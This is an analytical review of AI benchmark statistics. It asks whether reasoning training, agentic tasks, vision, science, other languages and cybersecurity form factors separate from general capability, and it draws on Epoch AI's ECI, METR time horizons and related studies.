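Separation could appear as a weaker correlation between the two groups of benchmarks, a second factor, or faster score growth in one group after the first reasoning models were released in September 2024. Any of these signs could appear without the others.

Suppose mathematics, coding and knowledge scores each have a variance of 1, and every pair correlates at 0.7. Reasoning training then raises mathematics and coding scores by two standard deviations in a random half of the models and leaves knowledge scores unchanged. This increases the variance of mathematics and coding scores from 1 to 2. The correlation between mathematics and coding rises to (0.7 + 1)/2, or 0.85, while the correlation of each with knowledge falls to 0.7/√2, or 0.49.

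| Models with reasoning training | Mathematics and coding | Mathematics and knowledge | Average gain of mathematics over knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Half | 0.85 | 0.49 | 1 standard deviation |
| All | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2 standard deviations |

In the middle row, an analyst would probably find a second factor for mathematics and coding. In the last row, mathematics has moved furthest ahead, but the factor is gone because every model has had the same boost. Correlations can therefore show the effect of reasoning training only while some models have had it and others haven't. Even then, if developers train their strongest models this way first, the correlation with knowledge may not fall at all, because those models also know more.

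### Knowledge was already partly separate

Ilić and Gignac needed a second factor for knowledge and reading. Ruan and colleagues extracted a second component from base models that emphasised mathematics and code. Both studies used models from before September 2024, so a knowledge factor in current scores would be weak evidence about the effect of reasoning training unless the factor had grown.

Model size is one likely source of the older separation. Hardy and colleagues found that the factor specific to MMLU-Pro still grows with model size after they remove general ability. A plausible explanation is that a model stores facts in its parameters, so a larger model can hold more. The factor has a reliability of 0.29, which makes it a poor measure of any single model's knowledge, but a trend across thousands of models can still be real. If the explanation is right, a small model with a lot of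 reasoning training should match a larger one in mathematics but do worse on obscure facts.

In more recent data, mathematics and coding scores are still correlated with knowledge scores. The loadings that Haznitrama and colleagues found imply a correlation of 0.81 between the programming problems of LiveCodeBench and the competition mathematics of AIME. For MMLU-Pro, the implied correlations are 0.76 with LiveCodeBench and 0.72 with AIME. These are lower, as separation would predict, but the gap is small, and parallel analysis kept no second factor. Krakauer found a near-zero correlation between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, though HumanEval is an old test on which strong models score close to the maximum, so a ceiling effect could be responsible.

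### Two versions of one model

Comparing a reasoning model with a non-reasoning version from the same family removes many of the differences that complicate a leaderboard. Epoch AI has ECI scores for several such pairs:

| Without reasoning | ECI | With reasoning | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |
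| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 146.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | 1.0 |

In the first three pairs, the 90% intervals don't overlap. The Qwen pair is the cleanest comparison because both versions came out on the same day, while Kimi's developer had four months to make other improvements. A gain of about 6 points equals roughly five months of recent progress at the frontier.

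The general index doesn't show which subjects produced the gain. If half of its weight were on mathematics and code, a rise of 6 points could come from a 6-point gain in every subject, or from a gain of about 12 points in mathematics and code and none in the rest. Separate indices for each subject, fitted to both versions of the same model, would distinguish these cases.

Growth rates have the same limitation. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. The two trends also cover mostly different years, since the last non-reasoning model to set a record in that series was GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Some of the difference could therefore come from other changes at about that time.

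### Knowing more and guessing less

Scores on factual tests can rise without any improvement in recall. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a large jump for GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Accuracy rose only modestly, and most of the jump came from a drop in the hallucination rate from 92% to 51% at maximum effort. The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of admitting that it doesn't know, on the questions it fails to get right.

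If two models each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions, a model with a hallucination rate of 92% gives 46 wrong answers and declines 4 times, while a model with a rate of 51% gives about 26 wrong answers and declines 24 times. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives the first model a score of 4 and the second a score of about 24, although they know equally much. An analyst who used that score in a factor analysis would risk mistaking caution for knowledge. Accuracy alone is a better measure of recall, and on that measure the newer model gained little.

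### How a domain index is fitted

Epoch AI publishes versions of the ECI for single subjects, including Math-ECI and, for software engineering, SWE-ECI. The method, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values from the general ECI. It refits only the model's capability, by minimising the squared errors between its predicted and actual scores on that subject's benchmarks.

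Suppose two mathematics benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, with difficulties of 150 and 160. A model scores 80% on the easier one and 60% on the harder one. Inverting the S-shaped curve gives 163.9 from the first score and 164.1 from the second, so the model's mathematics index is about 164 before any rescaling. If its general ECI is 158, it does as well in mathematics as a typical model whose general ECI is 6 points higher.

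This method can't show whether mathematics has grown faster than other subjects since 2024. For example, if general capability rises by 10 points while scores go from 20% to 80% on a mathematics benchmark and from 40% to 60% on a history benchmark, the general fit gives mathematics a slope of about 0.28 and history a slope of about 0.08. When the domain fit uses these slopes to convert the scores back into capability, both subjects rise by exactly 10 points.

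Rescaling has a similar effect. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 on the domain scales as well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out three months before OpenAI's first reasoning models and GPT-5 almost a year after them, so the rescaling removes any overall lead that mathematics gained between the two releases. Epoch AI warns against using the indices for long-term comparisons between subjects, but they can still show that a model or a developer's models have become relatively better at a subject.

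### How large a gap has to be

In September 2026, Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166, a record Math-ECI of 170 and a software engineering score (SWE-ECI) of 164. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general ECI, at 164, but a higher SWE-ECI, at 167.

The general ECI gives a rough idea of the error in these figures. The 90% intervals for the best models extend about 3 points either way. For Claude Opus 5, at 161.6, the interval runs from 158.9 to 164.7. Domain indices use fewer benchmarks, so their intervals will often be wider. If the errors in two scores are independent, the interval for the difference between them is √2 times as wide:

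| 90% interval of each score | Gap needed at 90% confidence | Gap needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ±3 points | 4.2 points | 5.1 points |
| ±4 points | 5.7 points | 6.7 points |

Astra's 6-point gap between mathematics and software is therefore probably real, but it only slightly exceeds the uncertainty in the scores. Fable 5.1's 3-point lead in software engineering does not exceed it. That lead may be more reliable than the table suggests if both models took the same tests, because an error in a benchmark's difficulty would then move both scores in the same direction. Astra's mathematics and software scores come from different benchmarks, so errors are less likely to cancel.

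The published intervals can also be too narrow. To calculate one, Epoch AI draws a plausible set of difficulties and slopes from the general fit, resamples the model's benchmark results, and refits its capability, usually 10,000 times in all. A model needs results on only two benchmarks in a subject to qualify. With two, half of the resamples contain the same benchmark twice, so the interval mostly reflects how far apart the two results are. In the example with estimates of 163.9 and 164.1, resampling would add almost no uncertainty, although two tests can easily agree by chance.

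In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record general ECI of 174 in November but did not report separate scores for mathematics or software. They put Astra at 169, 3 points above its September value. Because newer models have shifted the general scale, September's domain scores can't be compared with November's general scores.

### Mathematics and coding diverge between developers

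Anthropic's models have tended to be stronger in software than in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude had a SWE-ECI above their general ECI. Their Math-ECI was usually below their general ECI, but the gap was within 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so it may be closing. Burnham's "Claudiness" component similarly contrasts agentic tasks with research-level mathematics.

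Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 took first place on a revised version of FrontierMath in June 2026. This doesn't necessarily make mathematics a special strength, because Fable 5 also had the highest general ECI at the time. The best model overall will lead on many benchmarks, even in subjects where it is slightly weak for its level.

OpenAI's recent models show the opposite pattern, though not on every test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as state of the art in software engineering, but it ranked behind Fable 5.1 on the SWE-ECI. In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, led their benchmark of professional work overall but was bad at software engineering. The benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, or about 19 per field. If each task were scored pass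 or fail, a score of 50% in one field would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so I put more weight on the finding's agreement with Lee's result than on the finding alone.

These differences complicate the idea that reasoning training raises mathematics and coding together. Both subjects have answers that a program can check. If practice in one carried over fully to the other, a model that scored above its general ECI in mathematics would usually do so in coding too. Astra was 4 points above its general ECI in mathematics but 2 below it in software engineering. Limited transfer would explain this, but so would differences in the original training text, or software benchmarks that also test how well a model uses tools. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one base model on mathematics problems alone, then measure the change in coding and factual recall.

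Mathematical ability is becoming harder to measure because scores are nearing the maximum. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. In a least-squares fit, a score that high has less than 1% of the influence of a 50% score from a benchmark with the same slope. Epoch AI therefore calculates a domain index only for models that score between 5% and 95% on at least two of the domain's benchmarks.

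Differences of this size are compatible with high correlations. The 12 models from July 2026 in Epoch AI's data have general ECI scores with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Suppose each model's mathematics and software scores differ from its general score by independent amounts, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Scores in the two subjects would then correlate at 25/(25 + 9), or about 0.74, and more strongly in a table covering several years. But two models with the same general ECI would typically differ by about 4 points in mathematics, which is three to four months of progress at the frontier.

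## Are agentic and long-task scores growing faster than the general factor?

Agentic scores are rising very quickly, but there is little sign that they are outpacing the general factor by much. The comparison depends on the scale used to measure growth, and few available tasks are long enough to test the best models.

An agentic benchmark gives a model a goal and lets it act over many steps, for example by running code, browsing websites or editing files. *PACE* (2026) contrasts agentic benchmarks with static ones, where a model answers each question in a single turn. An agent has to recover from its mistakes, and its score depends on the software that connects the model to its tools. *PACE* argues that agentic tests still draw on abilities that cheaper static tests measure, such as planning and writing code, so a well-chosen set of static questions might predict agentic scores.

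### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of agentic progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the calculation for the suite of 228 tasks that METR used until its November 2026 update:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times per task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's value instead.
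2. Each AI model attempts the same tasks several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR aims for six runs per task and checks for successes that the model achieved by cheating.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, giving less weight to tasks from large groups of similar ones.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

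The curve has the form

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how steeply p falls each time t doubles. Setting p to 50% gives a horizon of 2^(α/β).

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts the average slope, β, at roughly 0.6. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would succeed on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 48 minutes.

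The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on them. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Measuring growth beyond the general factor

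To find out whether agentic ability is growing faster than general ability, an analyst can predict each model's agentic score from its position on the general factor:

ln(sᵢ/(1 − sᵢ)) = a + bGᵢ + rᵢ

Here sᵢ is model i's agentic score, Gᵢ is its position on the general factor, and rᵢ is the remainder. The analyst then plots the remainders against release date. If newer models tend to have higher remainders, agentic scores are growing faster than the general factor predicts. For time horizons, the logarithm of the horizon replaces the logit on the left side of the equation.

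The choice of scale can reverse the answer. Suppose an agentic score rises from 10% to 35% while a science score rises from 80% to 97%. The agentic score has gained more in percentage points (25 against 17) but less on the logit scale (1.6 against 2.1).

Whether progress seems to be slowing can also depend on the scale. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) found that the odds of solving a problem on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified grew about 5.8-fold a year between October 2024 and July 2026. At that rate, a score of 20% becomes 59% after one year, 89% after two and 98% after three. The yearly gain stays constant in logits (log-odds) but shrinks from 39 percentage points in the first year to 9 in the third.

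A model's log time horizon can rise without any new agentic skill, because long tasks consist of many steps and a general gain in reliability lets the model complete more of them in a row. If a model fails at 1% of steps and any failure ruins the task, it has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. Halving the failure rate to 0.5% doubles that to 138 steps, which can double the time horizon. On a test with one step per question, the same improvement would raise the score only from 99% to 99.5%.

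The same proportional increase in time horizon may not always mean the same gain in capability either. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and log time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. Tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

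Including agentic benchmarks in the general index also understates any lead they have over other benchmarks, because their growth raises the index too. If agentic scores rise by 3 units a year, other scores rise by 2, and agentic tests make up a third of the index's weight, the index rises by 2.33. Agentic scores then appear to lead by 0.67 units a year instead of 1. Leaving agentic benchmarks out of the index avoids this problem.

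Even then, the regression can hide growth, because general capability and release date are closely related. Their rank correlation is 0.88 in Zhu's larger dataset. If their ordinary (Pearson) correlation were also that high, the fitted slope b would absorb about 77% of any extra agentic growth, and the plot would show only the remaining 23%. An analyst can correct for this by including release date in the regression from the start, but would need more than four times as many models to separate the effects of capability and date as if the two were uncorrelated.

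### How fast horizons are growing, and how precisely

METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster recently. In January 2026, one of the measure's main developers at METR wrote that horizons had increased about sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling every three and a half months.

Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

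The intervals are so wide because few tasks are hard enough for these models. In the fitted curve, a task that a model completes 98% of the time provides about a thirteenth as much information as one it completes half the time. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the older suite within the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

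Human completion times are also less reliable for long tasks because, as Cotra notes, more of them are guesses. The January note warns that if METR has systematically misjudged the lengths of long tasks, it could also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

Other errors matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain human times, and no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would not affect the doubling time, because it would multiply every horizon by the same amount. The doubling time could be wrong, however, if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler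 could not test.

METR (2026) made a similar check when it introduced the 228-task suite in January, re-estimating the horizons of 14 models. The new values generally fell within the old intervals. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that on the update's judgment-based task of designing AI evaluations, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", whereas models were clearly below it a year ago. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

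A rough calculation suggests that horizons have grown about as fast as expected from the general index (ECI). GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes and an ECI of about 125, while GPT-5 had 137 minutes and 150, so the horizon doubled once for every 4.9 ECI points. At the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year, horizons should double about every 4.2 months, close to the observed 3.5 to 4 months.

The small difference could easily come from an error in a single horizon estimate. If GPT-5's true horizon were twice the estimate, the predicted doubling time would be 3.5 months; if it were half the estimate, 5.2 months. The ECI includes some agentic benchmarks, so this comparison may understate any extra growth in agentic and long-task scores.

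### Other domains have similar growth rates

In 2025, METR estimated horizons in other fields from existing benchmarks. For some benchmarks, it had scores on tasks of different lengths, so it could fit the full curve. For others, it had only an overall score, so it assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce that score.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
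|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured differently | about 20 months |

Time horizons on mathematics contests and science questions, which are not agentic, grew about as fast as those on METR's software tasks. On one mathematics exam, the doubling time was only about three months. If agentic skill had been growing faster than other skills, horizons on the software tasks should have grown noticeably faster than the rest.

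Computer use, in which a model operates websites and desktop programs, is agentic and had far shorter horizons, by a factor of about 50, or 5.6 doublings, according to METR's estimate at the time. With a doubling every four months, that is a delay of almost two years. A single general factor would produce similar growth from a lower starting point if computer-use tasks were simply harder for models. Part of the difficulty may be mechanical, since inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined in the paper that introduced OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark.

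These estimates are noisy. Many of the human times were approximate, and the assumed slope can distort the trend. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the true slope was much steeper than the assumed 0.6, so the approximate method exaggerated growth.

Time horizons do not suit some fields. In tests of video understanding, longer videos are barely harder for models, so a horizon has little meaning. OpenAI's o1 was also no less successful on better-paid freelance coding jobs, even though pay should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. Nguyen and Fithian cite research that found that the time humans need for a task poorly predicts AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

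### The agentic axis

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-axis version of the ECI, described earlier, tracks agentic ability on its own axis. Frontier progress on that axis appeared to accelerate with the latest releases, and by the end of August 2026 the best models were reaching the level of a skilled generalist. Based on the trend of the previous year and a half, the lab projected that models would surpass a committee of experts by mid-2027.

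The timing is very uncertain. In the six runs the lab used for its main forecast, the 95% intervals for when models overtake each human group extend as late as 2035. The other four runs place the human groups an average of 2.71 units lower on the agentic axis, so models would soon overtake all of them. The positions of the frontier models barely change, so the two sets of runs differ mostly in where they place the human groups, whose scores on agentic tasks come from only a handful of measurements.

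The four minority runs also place nine models from 2022 and 2023 higher than the other runs do, and nine small models from 2023 and 2024 lower. The estimate of long-run growth on the axis therefore depends partly on which runs one trusts.

Even a reliable acceleration on the agentic axis would not show that agentic ability was growing faster than general ability, because the four-axis version has no general factor for comparison and one unit on the agentic axis need not equal one unit on another axis. When scores are scarce, the estimated trend also depends on the lab's assumption about progress within model families.

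### The Remote Labor Index

The largest recent jump is on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

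The odds of success on the benchmark rose about 27-fold in 13 months, far faster than the 5.8-fold annual growth on SWE-bench Verified. But general capability also rose a lot, from an ECI of 150 for GPT-5, a leading model when the benchmark appeared, to 174 for Fable 5.2. For that rise to explain the entire jump, the benchmark would need a slope of about 0.14 logits per ECI point, an ordinary value between the 0.08 of WeirdML and the 0.21 of ARC-AGI.

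GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 169 in November, so the same slope predicts a score of 26%, close to its actual 21%. The general index therefore accounts for most of the difference between Astra and Fable 5.2, as well as the rise since 2025.

Both comparisons are imprecise. The best agent in October 2025 may have differed from GPT-5 in general capability, and a score of 2.5% is an unreliable baseline because an error of one percentage point there changes the logit about as much as an error of ten points at 41%. Still, the steep rise can't be taken as evidence of a separate agentic trend, since a single general factor would produce a very similar rise.

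### A distinct skill, targeted training or better software

If agentic scores are growing faster than the general factor, models may be acquiring a distinct skill, such as keeping track of a plan over hundreds of steps. Developers may also have started training for agentic tasks later than for other tests, so that these scores are catching up. Or the software around the model may have improved.

Models have some agentic ability before developers give them specialised training. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested six open base models and found that they solved between 12.5% and 26.7% of tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on others, but their order depended on the domain and the agent software. This pattern suggests a shared ability, which could be general rather than specific to agents.

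Developers also have good reason to target the kinds of tasks METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the decisive tasks involved cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, which OpenAI openly prioritised when it trained its Codex models. The post does not accuse developers of trying to raise their METR results, but a model trained heavily on these tasks could gain a long horizon without improving much at other long projects.

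Results from real work are mixed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Targeting could explain this, but an 80% horizon is a fragile measure of messy work. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible because the agent lacks access or information, even the most capable agent will barely reach 80% on the shortest tasks.

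Success rates closer to 50% suggest faster growth. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If the slope is 0.6, the horizon doubled about every four months, similar to the pace on METR's tasks. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents over those seven months, so the match could be partly luck.

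The evidence suggests that gains in agentic scores come mainly from better models, not better agent software. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026) compared general coding agents with agents built for data analysis. As the models improved, the general agents overtook the specialised ones. On one benchmark, a coding agent using GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 35 percentage points higher than one using o3. METR also found no significant difference between its own agent software and two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex.

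The three explanations predict different results in tests that nobody has to wait for a new model to run:

| Explanation | Where the extra growth should appear |
|---|---|
| Distinct skill | on new, private agentic tasks of many kinds, even with the same agent software |
| Later targeting | mostly on the kinds of tasks developers train for, from the time they start |
| Better software | in old models too, once testers rerun them with new software |

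Testing old and new models with both old and new software would separate the last explanation from the others. Suppose an old model scores 20% with old software and 30% with new software, while a new model scores 50% and 65%. The newer software adds 0.5 to 0.6 logits to either model, and the newer model adds 1.4 to 1.5 with either software, so most of the improvement would come from the model. This split would be less clear if developers had trained the new model for one particular piece of software, because the model might do badly with any other.

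To distinguish a general agentic skill from targeted training, testers would need to give models unfamiliar long tasks. They would also need static benchmark scores for the same models so that they could first subtract general ability. The single-subject training experiment suggested for mathematics would also work here, with cybersecurity tasks instead of mathematics problems.

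## Which domain-specific factors appear in science, language and vision benchmarks?

Visual tests show the most signs of a separate factor, though the samples are small. Science tests mostly follow the general factor, and so do tests in other languages, unless some models have had extra training in one of them. These results depend on which tests the battery includes, because a domain can form a factor only if several tests measure it.

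### How many tests a domain needs

If a battery has only one visual benchmark, factor analysis can't separate visual skill from measurement error, because both fall in the part of the score that the other factors don't explain. A second visual benchmark makes the skill detectable, because the unexplained parts of the two scores correlate. A third makes it possible to estimate how much each benchmark depends on the skill.

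Even then, the usual rules for counting factors can miss the skill. Suppose a battery has 12 benchmarks. The text benchmarks load at 0.85 on the general factor, while the visual ones load at 0.6 on the general factor and 0.7 on a visual factor. Visual skill then explains 49% of the variance in each visual benchmark, more than general ability does. The second eigenvalue depends on how many of the 12 are visual:

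| Visual benchmarks among the 12 | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 1.66 |

To retain a factor, Kaiser's rule requires an eigenvalue above 1, and parallel analysis required 1.57 in Zhu's table of 12 benchmarks. A visual factor would therefore need four visual benchmarks to pass parallel analysis, even with a skill this important. A one-factor result from a battery with a single multimodal benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether visual skill is separate.

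### Science: a subject or a lot of facts?

The two science benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed, GPQA Diamond and SciCode, were among the three with the highest loadings on the general factor. At most 11% of the variance in GPQA Diamond scores could therefore come from anything specific to science.

Maimon and colleagues used a much broader set of tests and didn't find a science factor either. GPQA loaded on graduate-level reasoning, while TriviaQA, another question-answering test, loaded on long-document comprehension. The researchers conclude that tasks group by the abilities they require, regardless of format or subject.

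Some of these groupings may reflect difficulty rather than domain. A test of paraphrases in news text shares a factor with a test about legal contracts, and the researchers suggest that this is because both are fairly simple and models score highly on them. GPQA could also stand apart from most of the 44 tasks only because it is harder.

The four-axis version of the ECI has a scientific axis, but it may mostly measure breadth of recall. On one of that axis's benchmarks, which covers hazardous chemistry, domain experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. Chemists specialise, so a wide-ranging exam favours a model trained on text from across the field, even if the chemists are better at research.

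A test battery would need several recall tests and several calculation tests in each of chemistry, biology and physics to distinguish a chemistry factor from breadth of knowledge. A residual factor shared by chemistry recall and biology recall would be breadth of knowledge, whereas one shared by chemistry recall and chemistry calculation would support a chemistry factor.

### Vision and abstract puzzles

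Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between a visual pattern puzzle and standard benchmarks, but with only 10 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. Burnham's second component, which contrasts video and image tests with agentic ones, also suggests that vision is partly separate from other abilities. GeoBench results suggest the same, because Gemini models tend to beat their predicted scores while several Claude models fall short. These last two findings overlap, since both use Epoch AI's data and partly reflect the same weakness in Claude models.

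For abstract puzzles, the main evidence is again the four-axis version, which puts ARC-AGI on a different axis from science questions. But its table includes human groups, who find the puzzles easy and the science hard, and a few such rows can greatly change the correlation between the two. For example, puzzle and science scores might correlate at 0.8 across 20 models. Adding two human groups that score three standard deviations above the models' average on puzzles and two below it on science would lower the correlation to 0.16, even though the models' scores are unchanged.

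Among models alone, ARC-AGI scores rise steeply with the ECI. This suggests that puzzle-solving is related to general ability, although newer models would tend to do better on both measures anyway.

A low score on a visual puzzle can mean either that the model misread the picture or that it couldn't find the rule. To distinguish these, testers could present the same puzzles as images and as text. A factor that appeared only in the image versions would be perception, while one that appeared in both would be closer to abstract reasoning.

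### Do other languages follow English?

Models do worse in languages with little text online, but this alone doesn't create a language factor, because correlations ignore average difficulty.

Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, separated these effects with seven open-weight models, 15 benchmarks and 63 languages. Average scores rose from 42% in the languages with the fewest resources to 70% in those with the most. The models largely agreed on which languages were hard. The researchers then divided the variance in scores that remained after they had accounted for measured features of the languages and average differences between benchmarks:

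| Source of variance | Understanding and knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| Model and benchmark combined | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Model and language combined | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| How much each model suffers when its tokenizer splits words into many pieces | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Language, alone or combined with benchmark | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| Noise | 6.3% | 13.8% |

The third row is where a language factor would show up, since it covers models that do unusually well or badly in particular languages. These differences are typically about 5 percentage points. From the whole table, one can roughly estimate how strongly scores should correlate across models:

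| Comparison | Understanding and knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark in two languages | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Two benchmarks in the same language | 0.79 | 0.36 |

On the reasoning tests, the benchmark matters more than the language. A model's score on a mathematics test in Bengali is a better guide to its score on the same test in Telugu than to its score on a common-sense test in Bengali. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that mathematics and common sense draw on different capabilities. However, the test format may contribute to this pattern, because the models wrote out solutions to the mathematics problems but only assigned probabilities to the options in the other tests. All these estimates are rough because they come from only seven models.

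The best predictor of a model's score in a language was how closely its internal representations of that language resembled its representations of English. Scores were 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning for each standard deviation increase in this similarity. This fits the idea that much of a model's ability in other languages comes through English, though the study didn't test whether raising the similarity would raise scores.

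Translation quality, which measures access to a language more directly, also correlates strongly with test scores. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) reports median correlations of 0.92 with AfriMMLU, a knowledge test in African languages, and 0.83 with Belebele, a reading test.

A faulty test can make models look weak in a language. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a task that leading models solved almost perfectly in English. In French, which has plenty of training text, GPT-5's score fell by 17.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 15.2%, sometimes more than in Swahili or Telugu. The models had similar trouble with French but did well in Russian, which suggests that the problem was the French test rather than the models. According to the paper, translation errors and details of the evaluation distort comparisons between languages.

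The link with English weakens once developers train models for a particular language. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared benchmark results with people's ratings of models' answers in Basque. Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the ratings. English benchmarks had a positive correlation that was not statistically significant, and Spanish benchmarks had no correlation on average. Some individual English and Spanish benchmarks had large negative correlations, because gains in Basque came with losses in other languages.

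*MuBench* (2025), which covers 61 languages, found a similar trade-off in two groups of regional models, Babel and Sailor2, which improved in their target languages but often got worse elsewhere. An analyst who included many regional models would probably find language factors that don't appear in scores from general-purpose models alone.

### Is cybersecurity on a different trend?

Open-weight models seem further behind in cybersecurity than in general. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured that 6-7 month gap in October 2026 using the Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity version of the index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the general gap at 93 days, or about three months, on 3 December.

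These figures differ in the open model and date used, as well as in subject. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index to find when a closed model first matched Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model. Barry's comparison came before the release of Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the best open model in it was GLM-5.3. The date also matters because such a gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind at its release.

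Epoch AI has a more comparable figure from its general ECI, where open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on its own cybersecurity tests, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

| Measure | Leading open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber ECI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
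| AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| General ECI, average since January 2026 | various | 4 months |
| Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The October issue of *The Epoch Brief* lists a Cyber ECI of 160 for GLM-5.3 and 171 for the closed leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This 11-point gap is only 3 points wider than the average gap of 8 on Epoch AI's general index. The two scales aren't strictly equivalent, and 3 points is within the error of most ECI scores. According to the newsletter, some cybersecurity scores are also based on only a few tests.

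Open models may well have a particular weakness in cybersecurity, but these data are only weak evidence for it. Regressing cybersecurity scores on general ability, as suggested for agentic scores, would be a better test. If the weakness is confirmed, it could also come from what developers choose to train for, as the "Claudiness" component may.

### Rating the questions instead

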